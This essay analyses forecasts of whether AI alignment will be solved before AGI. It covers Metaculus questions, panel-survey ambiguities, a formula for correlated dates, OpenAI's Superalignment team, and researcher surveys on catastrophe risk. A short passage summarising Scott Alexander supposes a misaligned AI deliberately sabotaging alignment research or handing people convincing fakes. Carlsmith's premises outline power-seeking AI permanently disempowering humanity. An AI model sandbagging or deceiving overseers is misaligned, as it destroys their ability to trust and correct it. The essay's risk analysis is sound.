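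It is also unclear how many forecasters follow the scoring incentive. In November 2025, the community prediction that humans would be extinct five years after AGI was 1.8%, from 142 forecasters. Nobody could collect points for correctly predicting extinction, so if everyone forecast purely for points, the prediction should be as close to zero as the site allows. Since it is higher, at least some forecasters seem to be reporting what they believe.

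### Forecasting what a panel will say

Metaculus once asked people to predict when top forecasters would, as of July 2022, expect AGI to arrive. The rationale was that forecasts about AGI itself provide little feedback for many years, while questions about forecasters' later opinions can be resolved soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method on its LEAP panel for questions that would be hard to settle with a written rule. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predict what percentage of the panel will say in December 2030 that each scenario is closest to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

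A reader on the EA Forum raised two objections to the institute's original description of these numbers as plain probabilities, which the institute has since corrected. First, the panel will choose the best match among three scenarios, so if AI progress is much slower than in the slow scenario, the panel will still have to choose "slow", even though much of that scenario has not come true. Second, a predicted share is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not determine whether her chance of winning is 70% or 90%.

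Two hypothetical panelists, Alice and Bob, could both expect an average of 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, yet disagree about the chance that a majority will. Alice thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose it and a 77% chance that none will, so she gives a majority a 23% chance. Bob is certain that exactly 23% will choose it, because he thinks the evidence will be ambiguous and the panel will split, so he gives a majority no chance. The expected share equals the probability of a majority only in a case like Alice's, where the panel always agrees.

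Some people thought the mistake was small, since the low share for the slow scenario still suggested that few experts expected little progress. But one of the forecasters, who had been defending the survey, admitted that he himself had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win more votes than the others. He called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

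The dispute shows a problem with using a panel to settle forecasts about alignment. An average answer of 30% to "What share of the panel will say in 2035 that alignment is solved?" could come from people who expect either a clear success or a clear failure, or from people who expect an endless argument over definitions. Arb Research avoids this in *AI safety forecasting questions* by setting a threshold of 85% of researchers, so that its forecasters give the probability of a definite event. That event still depends on researchers' opinions, which alignment researchers have misjudged before. In 2024 they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about significant progress.

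Forecasting questions about surveys can also be ambiguous about which answer counts. One Manifold market will settle on the chance of extremely bad outcomes that AI researchers give in a later ESPAI survey. A user pointed out that ESPAI has two versions of the question, with medians of 5% and 10%. Even a trader who knew the survey results exactly could be off by a factor of two without knowing which version counted.

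Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers* is about the opinions researchers will hold once an AI is better at AI research than the average human researcher. Sixteen traders gave a 67% chance that the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be above 10%, and a 25% chance that it would be above 20%. The market can settle only if researchers are still alive then, and having survived the arrival of AGI may by itself lower their estimates.

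*How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* has a more modest plan, in which a few researchers would each write a list of questions such as "how will I rank the importance of X in 3 years?", promise to answer them later, and open a market on each one. It suggests that the ideal person would be fairly new to alignment research and expect to stay in it for several years. One reader volunteered in the comments. These markets would settle in years instead of decades, and the traders would nearly always live to see the result. Each market would forecast one researcher's later opinion, which is more useful for choosing a research project than for estimating whether the field will solve alignment in time.

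### Metaculus's record on AI

The best reason to trust a forecasting site is a good record on similar questions. Metaculus has a good record on AI, but an early tally of its resolved questions only weakly supports its forecasts about alignment.

The site had 41 questions about the date of some event in AI, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than forecasters expected. This is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, because most of the questions covered long periods and the early events resolve first. A fairer test is to compare how many events forecasters expected by then with how many happened. They had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Even using the lowest probability in each band, they should have expected nearly six of the 11 to happen, but only four did. Forecast dates for weak AGI have also moved later. The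 Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 opened, and by March 2026 it was 11 April 2028.

Sixteen questions required a number, such as how many papers on a topic would appear in a given year. Eight results pointed to faster or less safe progress than forecasters had expected, and eight to slower or safer progress, so there was no bias in either direction. But the forecasters were much too sure of themselves. Only two results fell inside the range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, when about eight should have. If the ranges had been well judged and the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 1 in 480.

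The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.2027, only a little better. A perfectly calibrated group making the same forecasts would expect about the same score (0.2032), so the forecasters seem to have judged their own uncertainty accurately.

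The forecasters did, however, expect too much to happen. Forty-one of these questions were about whether some development in AI would occur by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, a result of 11 or fewer would occur about 2.5% of the time. Progress in different areas of AI tends to speed up and slow down together, so the true chance is higher. Some developments failed to happen simply because nobody had tried the task, or because a team had met the technical requirement but not sent the result to a journal. Another forecast was far off because Bitcoin mining had raised the price of graphics processors.

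The control-problem question also depends on a development happening by a deadline. If forecasters overestimate the chance of such events, the true chance may be below 1%. But the settled questions all lasted less than a year, with a median of 77 days, and a tendency to overestimate on short questions may not carry over to one that lasts for years.

A record of this size can't show whether 1% is right, either. If Metaculus had 41 questions at 1% and the forecasts were correct, there would be a 66% chance that none resolved yes. If the true chance were 5% for each question, there would still be a 12% chance that none did. Reliably distinguishing 1% from 5% takes hundreds of resolved questions, and very few questions about alignment have resolved.

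Some forecasting questions about AI safety are easy to settle, but they don't measure whether alignment will be solved. In 2022 Metaculus forecasters expected AI-safety preprints to average at least 1,120 a year over the five years to 2026, twice the 2021 figure of 560. Their forecast for the decade to 2031 was less than twice their five-year total, which would mean fewer papers a year in the second half. The 2022 Metaculus essay calls a slowdown in the field doubtful and suggests that researchers will stop using the keywords that decide which papers count. It also warns against treating paper counts as a measure of progress, partly because some safety researchers don't publish.

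Even questions with clear answers need someone to resolve them. The person who wrote many of the overdue AI questions on Metaculus once said he intended to resolve up to 40 of them within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. Arb Research thought the site's large AI tournament had only "bounded success". If there was room for only one platform, it recommended trying Manifold next, mainly to learn whether Manifold would do better. For questions that might never resolve, it suggested paying an established forecasting group such as Samotsvety for its estimates.

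## Comparing the expected date of a solution with the expected date of AGI

The 1% on Metaculus depends on when alignment will be solved and when AGI will arrive, but forecasters did not have to state either date. In 2022, Apart Research, which proposed the panel of fifteen experts, estimated when researchers would solve alignment, took a forecast of when AGI would arrive, and computed the chance that the solution would come first. The result was 58.73%, about six times the 10% that Metaculus had shown for the control problem that April.

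### How Apart Research got 58.73%

Apart Research based its solution date on a meeting of fourteen people in London. They drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard, then their expected dates for solving alignment. Very few of them had ever worked out a date for alignment, and the dates of those few "ended at 15 years hence, in 2037". Apart Research used 2037 as the median, which it called optimistic, and assumed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years. For AGI, it used the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI.

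A simulation then draws one random date from each forecast and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the solution comes before AGI is the probability that alignment is solved first.

Apart Research said that the curve was only an illustration, and the input can't support more than that. If 2037 was the latest date on the whiteboard and not the middle one, the median should be earlier and the chance of solving alignment before AGI higher. But people who doubt that alignment is solvable have no date to give, and the normal curve leaves them out almost entirely, with only about a 0.1% chance that the problem is still open in 2067. Someone who gave a 20% chance that alignment is never solved and otherwise accepted the calculation would get a 47% chance of solving it before AGI.

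The curve also implies a 7% chance that researchers had solved alignment before 2022, and each of those draws counts as a success. Without them, the result falls to about 56%.

Apart Research then used the solution date to adjust estimates of catastrophe. It averaged the published estimates of 24 people, which gave 28.73%, and assumed that a solution would work 90% of the time. If F(t) is the chance of a solution by year t, the adjusted risk from AGI arriving in that year is

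28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × F(t)).

For 2037, when F is one half, this comes to 15.8%. But according to a footnote to the calculation, many of the 24 estimates already allow for safety research, so the adjustment counts some of that research twice.

### Which AGI forecast went in

The AGI date is easier to check. Hadshar, who reviewed AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the Metaculus medians on 31 October 2022 were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. Apart Research's formula refers to weak AGI, but a median of 2028 is nearly impossible to reconcile with 58.73%.

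An AGI forecast with that median puts half its probability before 2028. The solution curve gives only an 18% chance of a solution by then, so that half can add at most 9 percentage points to the chance that a solution comes first. The later half would have to add almost all of its 50 points, which means a solution would have to be 99% likely to come first if AGI arrived after 2028. That would require an AGI forecast with no probability between 2028 and about 2060. A bell curve centred on 2028, with the same ten-year spread as the solution date, gives a 26% chance that a solution comes first.

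A curve centred on 2040 gives 58.4%, almost exactly the published result. Apart Research may have used the strong question by mistake, or it may have had an old copy of the weak one, whose median in April 2022 was 2037. That median would give 50% with a symmetric curve, and more with a long tail of late dates.

### The formula for two dates

A reader objected that the simulation draws the two dates independently, which the reader thought was very unlikely to be right. Apart Research agreed that the two timelines could interact in many ways and left the details to a later post.

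For normal curves, one extra number is enough to include such a link. Let S be the date of the solution and A the date of AGI, with means m_S and m_A, standard deviations s_S and s_A, and correlation r. If r is 0, a forecaster who learns that AGI will be late has no reason to change her date for the solution. If r is close to 1, she should move it back too. The solution comes first when the gap A − S is positive. If the two dates are jointly normal, the gap is normal as well, with mean m_A − m_S and variance s_S² + s_A² − 2 r s_S s_A. So

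P(S < A) = Φ( (m_A − m_S) / √(s_S² + s_A² − 2 r s_S s_A) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If the mean solution date is 2037, the mean AGI date is 2032, and both dates have a standard deviation of 10 years, then at r = 0 the formula gives a probability of Φ(−5/√200), or 36%, that the solution comes first. At r = 0.8 the denominator shrinks from 14.1 to 6.3 years, and the probability falls to 21%.

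| Mean AGI date | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| 2042 | 61% | 64% | 79% |

A positive correlation between the two dates makes whichever order a forecaster already expects more certain, so it is bad news for someone who expects AGI first. Forecasters sometimes find it reassuring that better AI will also speed up alignment research, but this helps only if it moves the mean date of the solution earlier relative to that of AGI.

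An ordinary set of beliefs can produce a correlation of 0.8. Suppose both dates depend on the same milestone, such as AI that can do a researcher's job, and each then takes some further time of its own. If both dates have standard deviations of 10 years, r is 0.8 when the date of the milestone has a standard deviation of about 9 years and each further wait has one of about 4.5. Many people who follow AI probably hold similar beliefs, since they are very unsure when capable systems will arrive and somewhat less unsure about what happens next.

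### What makes the dates move together

The strongest link between the two dates is that AI may do much of the alignment research. When Jan Leike led the Superalignment team at OpenAI, he told AXRP that his colleagues had tried hard to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not smart enough". If better models arrived late, he said, the project might take longer, "but for the best reasons", because the danger would come later too.

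He also argued that the link favours alignment. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so equal help from AI should matter more to the smaller group. For example, if AI does the work of 3,000 extra researchers in each of two fields, one with 300 people and one with 6,000, the first field grows to 11 times its size and the second grows by half. This argument depends on AI helping both fields equally, but companies decide where their computing power goes, and they earn more from capable models.

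In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares abilities instead of dates. He asks whether the "dumbest AI that can solve the alignment problem" will come before an AI that humans couldn't stop from taking over. The first might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since developers could run millions of copies for what would feel to the copies like centuries. On this view, if the AI that can solve alignment comes first, alignment will be solved in time whether AI progress is fast or slow.

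Alexander also gives reasons why the order could be unfavourable. Alignment is partly philosophical, unlike the tasks with clear right answers that companies train AI on most. A misaligned system might also pretend to work on the problem and fail on purpose. He replies that such a system has its own reason to solve alignment, because it wants its successor to share its goals. It would then have to do good research in secret while giving people convincing fakes, which is harder to hide than laziness. This reply depends on people having reasonably good ways to check the results.

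The two dates would move together even if AI systems did none of the research, because alignment methods need systems to be tested on. If somebody published the eventual solution in 2026, nobody could test it on the systems it was meant for, and few people would have much reason to trust it. The standard for a solution may also rise as systems become more capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports an impression that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

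A slowdown makes the date of AGI depend on the date of the solution. If developers would delay AGI by up to w years to wait for a solution, it is in time when S < A + w, which adds w to the formula's numerator. With a mean AGI date of 2032, a two-year wait raises the chance from 36% to 42% at r = 0, and from 21% to 32% at r = 0.8. The gain is about twice as large at r = 0.8 because the gap between the dates is more predictable, so more of the late solutions are less than two years late.

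The time needed to apply a solution has the opposite effect. If developers need two years to build a new method into their systems, that cancels the two-year wait.

Leike described to AXRP how a delay could break down. In his example, a company has a model that is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried, and each week of delay costs something like a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, find nothing conclusive, and ask again. He thought the best protection was to get very good at measuring alignment, so that there would be less to argue about. Forecasters did not expect much restraint from OpenAI. In June 2026, a Metaculus question on OpenAI's "assist clause", its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, stood at 8% for 2031.

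Competition can also bring AGI forward, and it may take staff and computing power away from alignment, so an early AGI goes with a late solution. This negative correlation moves both rows of the table towards 50%. Leike raises a slightly different worry in *Alignment is not solved*, that as AI takes over AI research, capabilities could improve so quickly that little time remains to align superintelligence. In the formula, this shortens the gap without necessarily changing the correlation.

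### OpenAI's four-year target

The best-known date for a solution comes from a goal OpenAI set in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. According to a footnote, solving the problem includes convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it has been solved.

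Leike gave AXRP a rough schedule:

- By mid-2025, the team would know which techniques it could use to align an automated alignment researcher.
- By mid-2026, it would be mostly done with building that researcher.
- By mid-2027, people and AI would have used it to work out how to align superintelligence.

He chose four years because the goal felt ambitious but achievable, and because a solution by then would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner, the team would change its plan. The target therefore came largely from a view of when a solution would be needed, so 2027 should not be used as the formula's estimate of S.

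The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, and the company folded the team into its other research, Fortune (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg. Four days later Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the team's work, it had never received the promised computing power. Leike's argument that the smaller field would gain more had assumed that alignment would get its share.

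OpenAI has since closed two other teams with related work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in February 2026 that the company had closed a seven-person team promoting its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The other team, Preparedness, monitored catastrophic risks. Other groups took over its duties, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Neither team was responsible for aligning superintelligence, so their closures are weak evidence about the date of a solution.

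Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* covers the original target, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. In June 2026, the community prediction was 1%, from 218 forecasters. Because the deadline is fixed, this forecast does not depend on when AGI arrives, unlike the forecast for the control-problem question.

If there is no solution by mid-2026, Apart Research's curve implies about a 3% chance of one in the following twelve months. That is higher than the 1% on Metaculus, but the Metaculus question is narrower. It counts only an announcement by OpenAI, which could be mistaken, and not a solution from anyone else. The two sources differ little on the near term. The difference between 58.73% and the 1% for the control problem comes mainly from the later years of the curve and from the AGI date.

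### Researchers rarely name a date

Few alignment researchers now predict the year in which alignment will be solved. In January 2026 Leike wrote that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight", but gave no date for it or for aligning superintelligence. The researchers quoted in Transformer discuss the probability of disaster and the conditions for avoiding it. Not naming a year may be sensible, since a researcher who expects AI to finish the work would mostly be forecasting AI progress.

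Alexander comes closest to a dated forecast, though he writes about alignment and doesn't research it. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI systems match the best human alignment researchers in the early 2030s. They get good at detecting deception inside other models without fully understanding how those models work. Superintelligent systems that people have learned to trust then solve the rest of the problem, so a complete solution comes in the late 2030s at the earliest.

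By Alexander's dates, alignment would therefore be solved several years after AGI. That may still be in time for the deadline he cares about, the point after which people could no longer stop a hostile AI, which he expects in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He gives a 25% chance that this point comes within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. If alignment were solved three years after AGI, and this delay were independent of the gap between AGI and the deadline, the chance of solving it in time would be 75%. With a ten-year delay, it would be 50%. These forecasts come from one person, who describes himself as ignorant of the technical details.

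Data on past research might give a better estimate of the solution date than intuition does. A reader of Apart Research's post suggested checking how long the work took under old research grants, such as those from the US defence research agency DARPA, that were about as mathematical or applied as alignment. Apart Research liked the idea and planned to look at how long mathematical problems had stayed open, and at how progress in fields such as solar cells had varied with the number of papers.

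The reader also objected that a grant resembles one part of alignment more than the whole field, so a forecaster has to combine estimates for the parts, and the result depends on how correlated their successes are. Suppose alignment requires solving five sub-problems and each has an 80% chance of being solved by 2037. If they are independent, the chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one breakthrough would solve them all, the chance is 80%.

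## Estimates of catastrophe from too little safety research

Few people have published a date or probability for solving alignment, but many have published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Writers often cite these estimates as if they were forecasts that alignment will fail.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a broad consensus that "catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI pose a significant threat". Its evidence includes the 2023 ESPAI survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. That question did not mention misalignment, so the 38% could include researchers who fear that a dictator will use perfectly obedient AI to rule forever. The same passage cites Dario Amodei's 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically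 wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which does not specify a cause either.

People can make the same mistake with the slang term p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines it as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but a footnote quotes a wider definition that covers any existential catastrophe from AI. The first work gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives it as 10–20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, and that the estimates also depend on what people assume about alignment and how institutions will respond.

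### What an estimate of catastrophe implies

Suppose that advanced AI arrives. Catastrophe can then follow whether or not researchers have solved alignment in time, so

P(catastrophe) = P(not solved) × P(catastrophe given not solved) + P(solved) × P(catastrophe given solved).

The last term covers disasters such as a war fought with obedient AI. A forecaster who counts only disasters caused by alignment failure can drop this term and keep only the first product.

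Three people with very different views of alignment research could all give 5%.

| Forecaster | P(not solved) | P(catastrophe given not solved) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects researchers to succeed | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Undecided | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Certain they will fail | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The forecaster in the bottom row might think that companies will keep unaligned systems locked down, or that such systems will do damage people can repair. Readers cannot tell from her 5% estimate that she has no hope for alignment research.

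A P(catastrophe) estimate still sets a minimum for P(not solved), because P(catastrophe given not solved) cannot exceed 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%. If both figures cover only disasters from misaligned AI, Yudkowsky must think there is at least a 95% chance that alignment won't be solved, while LeCun's figure is so low that it is compatible with almost any view of whether it will be.

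A forecast of failure also requires the other factor. Someone who accepts Metaculus's 1% chance of solving the control problem before weak AGI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control, must think an unsolved control problem leads to catastrophe about 10% of the time (10% / 99%). This calculation works for one person with one deadline in mind, but it is much less reliable when the 1% and the 10% come from different groups.

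Even when the same group answers both questions, multiplying its median estimates may not give its median estimate of catastrophe. Suppose three people put the probability that alignment is not solved at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the probability of catastrophe if it is not solved at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

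Estimates also differ in their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. It also relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If someone with Williams's view thought regulation was 60% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, their overall three-year estimate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%.

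Low estimates need the same adjustment. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or curb AI. Their low estimates may depend on that regulation, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to regulate.

### Extinction and loss of control in ESPAI

ESPAI has one question that names loss of control as the cause of human extinction or disempowerment. Katja Grace writes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the older question, about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", seemed ambiguous to her in retrospect, so she added two explicit ones. Both asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", one from "future AI advances" and the other from "human inability to control future advanced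 AI systems". The 2023 wave added a version of the "future AI advances" question limited to the next 100 years.

| Cause | 2022: people | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: people | 2023: median | 2023: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

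*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 14.4% as the researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk. The question asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, and the median answer was 5%.

The survey's estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI (10%) was higher than its estimate for extinction from AI advances in general (5%), even though the first event is a case of the second and so can't be more probable. No respondent gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one of the questions, chosen at random. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested two possible explanations for the gap, which were noise from the random split and the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits one's mental picture.

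Grace favoured a version of the first explanation, that the true median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can double a median. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, between 41.2% and 51.4% of people gave at least 10%, depending on which of the three questions they answered. Only the question about control had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must belong to it. Its median was twice as high because the share of people answering 10% or above was, at most, about ten percentage points higher.

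Comparing the means is a better way to test whether the gap is due to chance. The standard error of the difference between the means of two random groups is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of each group's answers and n is the number of people in it. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In 2023 they differed by 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger and the standard error was only 1.2. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably does raise the answers a little.

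The representativeness heuristic could produce such an effect. The phrase about losing control gives respondents a specific story, while "future AI advances" requires them to think of ways things might go wrong, and they may miss some. Alternatively, some people may read the control question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI. Someone who puts a 30% chance on losing control and a 30% chance on extinction if that happens should answer 9%, but would answer 30% under this reading. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should catch the most common misreadings but perhaps not all of them.

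The older question produced a similar anomaly. In 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though an outcome can be extremely bad without being as bad as extinction. The older question also told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should have raised the number if anything. The gap may come from the format, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and giving something to each leaves less for the worst. If so, the format changed the mean by about twice as much as the mention of control did.

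In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts reports that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, so that figure is not due to enthusiasts for the subject. A 10% median for catastrophe through loss of control means only that about half of respondents think the chance of such a catastrophe is at least 10%. The researchers who rated alignment harder than other AI problems could think the chance of failure is 10% or 90%.

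In the 2024 wave, the median for the general question rose to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio reports that across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, a bare majority as in 2023, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania gives the quartiles for that wave as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Respondents may disagree more or less than this about alignment itself. People who answered 1% and 25% might both expect researchers to fail and differ only about how much harm would follow.

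### Bensinger's survey of people working on AI risk

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran the 2021 survey to test an earlier guess about safety researchers' pessimism. It included questions about two causes of disaster, one of them a lack of research. That May, he sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He directly contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, and colleagues passed the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied, and none listed DeepMind as an affiliation.

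Both questions asked how likely it was that the future as a whole would turn out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". They named different causes:

1. "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
2. AI systems that fail to do, or to optimize for, what their deployers "wanted/intended"

The second question is close to the usual definition of alignment, so an answer to it estimates the product in the decomposition, the chance that alignment fails and the failure ruins the future. The first question is about how much research could help. In his notes, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the actual future with one in which humanity had made a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 subjective years before AGI. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a high answer to the second question and a low one to the first, because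 they think no amount of research would have helped.

The median answers were 20% for too little safety research and 30% for AI that does not do what its deployers intended, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability to the second question, 5 to the first, and 9 gave both the same. Bensinger published the anonymised answers, so readers can calculate the median for each organisation.

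| Affiliation | People | Median, too little research | Median, AI not doing what deployers intended | Range for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% | 2–30% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% | 10–56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 6–50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Not given | 16 | 20% | 35% | 3–95% |

The lowest estimate from MIRI staff was higher than every estimate from staff at OpenAI, FHI, Open Philanthropy and CHAI, so the overall result depends somewhat on how many MIRI staff reply. Excluding the five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation lowers the mean for the second question from 40% to 35%. Some of the 16 respondents who gave no affiliation may also work at MIRI.

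Of the 19 respondents covered by Bensinger's 2017 guess, 11 (58%) answered the first question with a probability above 10%, short of the 80% he had guessed. He thought opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, and also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

The respondents' comments show how much of the spread comes from reading the questions differently:

- One person from MIRI gave 26% and 66%. Researchers might solve alignment, this person wrote, but whoever builds the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might also always cost capability, so that competition leads to disaster, or it might be impossible.
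- Another respondent gave 20% and 90%, because technical research is necessary but many other things have to go right too.
- A respondent from FHI gave 10% and 50%, and had counted futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI and so loses its benefits. On a narrower reading, the 50% would be about 15%.
- Someone else from FHI noticed that the people deploying an AI may have bad intentions, in which case the future could be better if the AI ignored them. Taking the question literally lowered this person's answer from 56% to 38%.
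- A respondent from OpenAI assumed that the research happened first and that the builders of AGI might then ignore it. If the researchers were building the AGI themselves, the answer to the first question would have doubled, from 15% to about 30%.

One respondent was also unsure whether "drastically less" covered a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still. When readers later asked Bensinger about the phrase, he said he would count losing 10% of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe. Others use the term to mean that very little of that potential remains. He had left the threshold vague because he thought the worst AI scenarios would lose nearly everything, so the exact figure would rarely matter.

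Several people also distrusted their own numbers. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another gave ranges instead of single numbers, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second.

A separate survey of 75 people at an overlapping set of organisations asked about existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse, and got a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger's second question is narrower because it leaves out misuse by the deployers, but its estimates were again higher, with a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

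Differences in who responded explain part of the gap. About 19% of the people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the other. But the mean for his second question was still 28% among people who named some other organisation, so MIRI staff can't account for the whole gap. The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger's survey had a blank box, while the other offered a list of percentages starting at 0.0001%, with 14 options below 10% and only 2 above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he puts a high probability on disaster. With only 44 and 75 respondents, chance can account for some of the rest.

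### Carlsmith's premise about difficulty

ESPAI's question about difficulty compares alignment with "other problems in AI", and Bensinger's questions don't mention difficulty. Joe Carlsmith came closer to putting a number on the difficulty of alignment in his 2022 paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, which Grace and colleagues cite for the argument connecting power-seeking with extinction. He splits the argument into six premises about what happens by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

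| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
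| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The third premise compares the difficulty of building an aligned system with that of building a misaligned one that people would still want to deploy, not with the difficulty of other AI problems such as computer vision or theorem proving. A researcher could think alignment is the hardest problem in AI and still reject the premise because she expects unaligned systems to misbehave so obviously that nobody would want to deploy them. Better tests for misalignment would make the premise less likely to be true, even if aligning a system became no easier, because they would make dangerous systems less attractive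 to deploy.

The premise also covers only the gap in difficulty between building a safe system and building a tempting but power-seeking one, not how hard either is to build. If a company could build the power-seeking system in a month and the safe one in a year, the premise would be true, but alignment would be solved within a year. If the power-seeking system took 30 years and the safe one 31, the premise would be false, and alignment would remain unsolved for three decades. The danger depends on whether developers wait for the safe version, which Carlsmith leaves to the fourth premise.

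A system counts as safe if it never seeks power in unintended ways on any input it meets after deployment, so one that goes wrong once in a million cases could fail this standard. It does not have to share human values or be good at moral reasoning.

If the first three premises hold, the chance of catastrophe is 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. The third premise, on difficulty, roughly corresponds to "not solved" in the decomposition, with P(catastrophe given not solved) at 25%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, putting the difficulty premise at 80% gives a total of about 10%, and putting it at 10% gives a little over 1%. These totals leave out disasters in which somebody deploys an unsafe system, perhaps out of carelessness, even though a safe one is not much harder to build.

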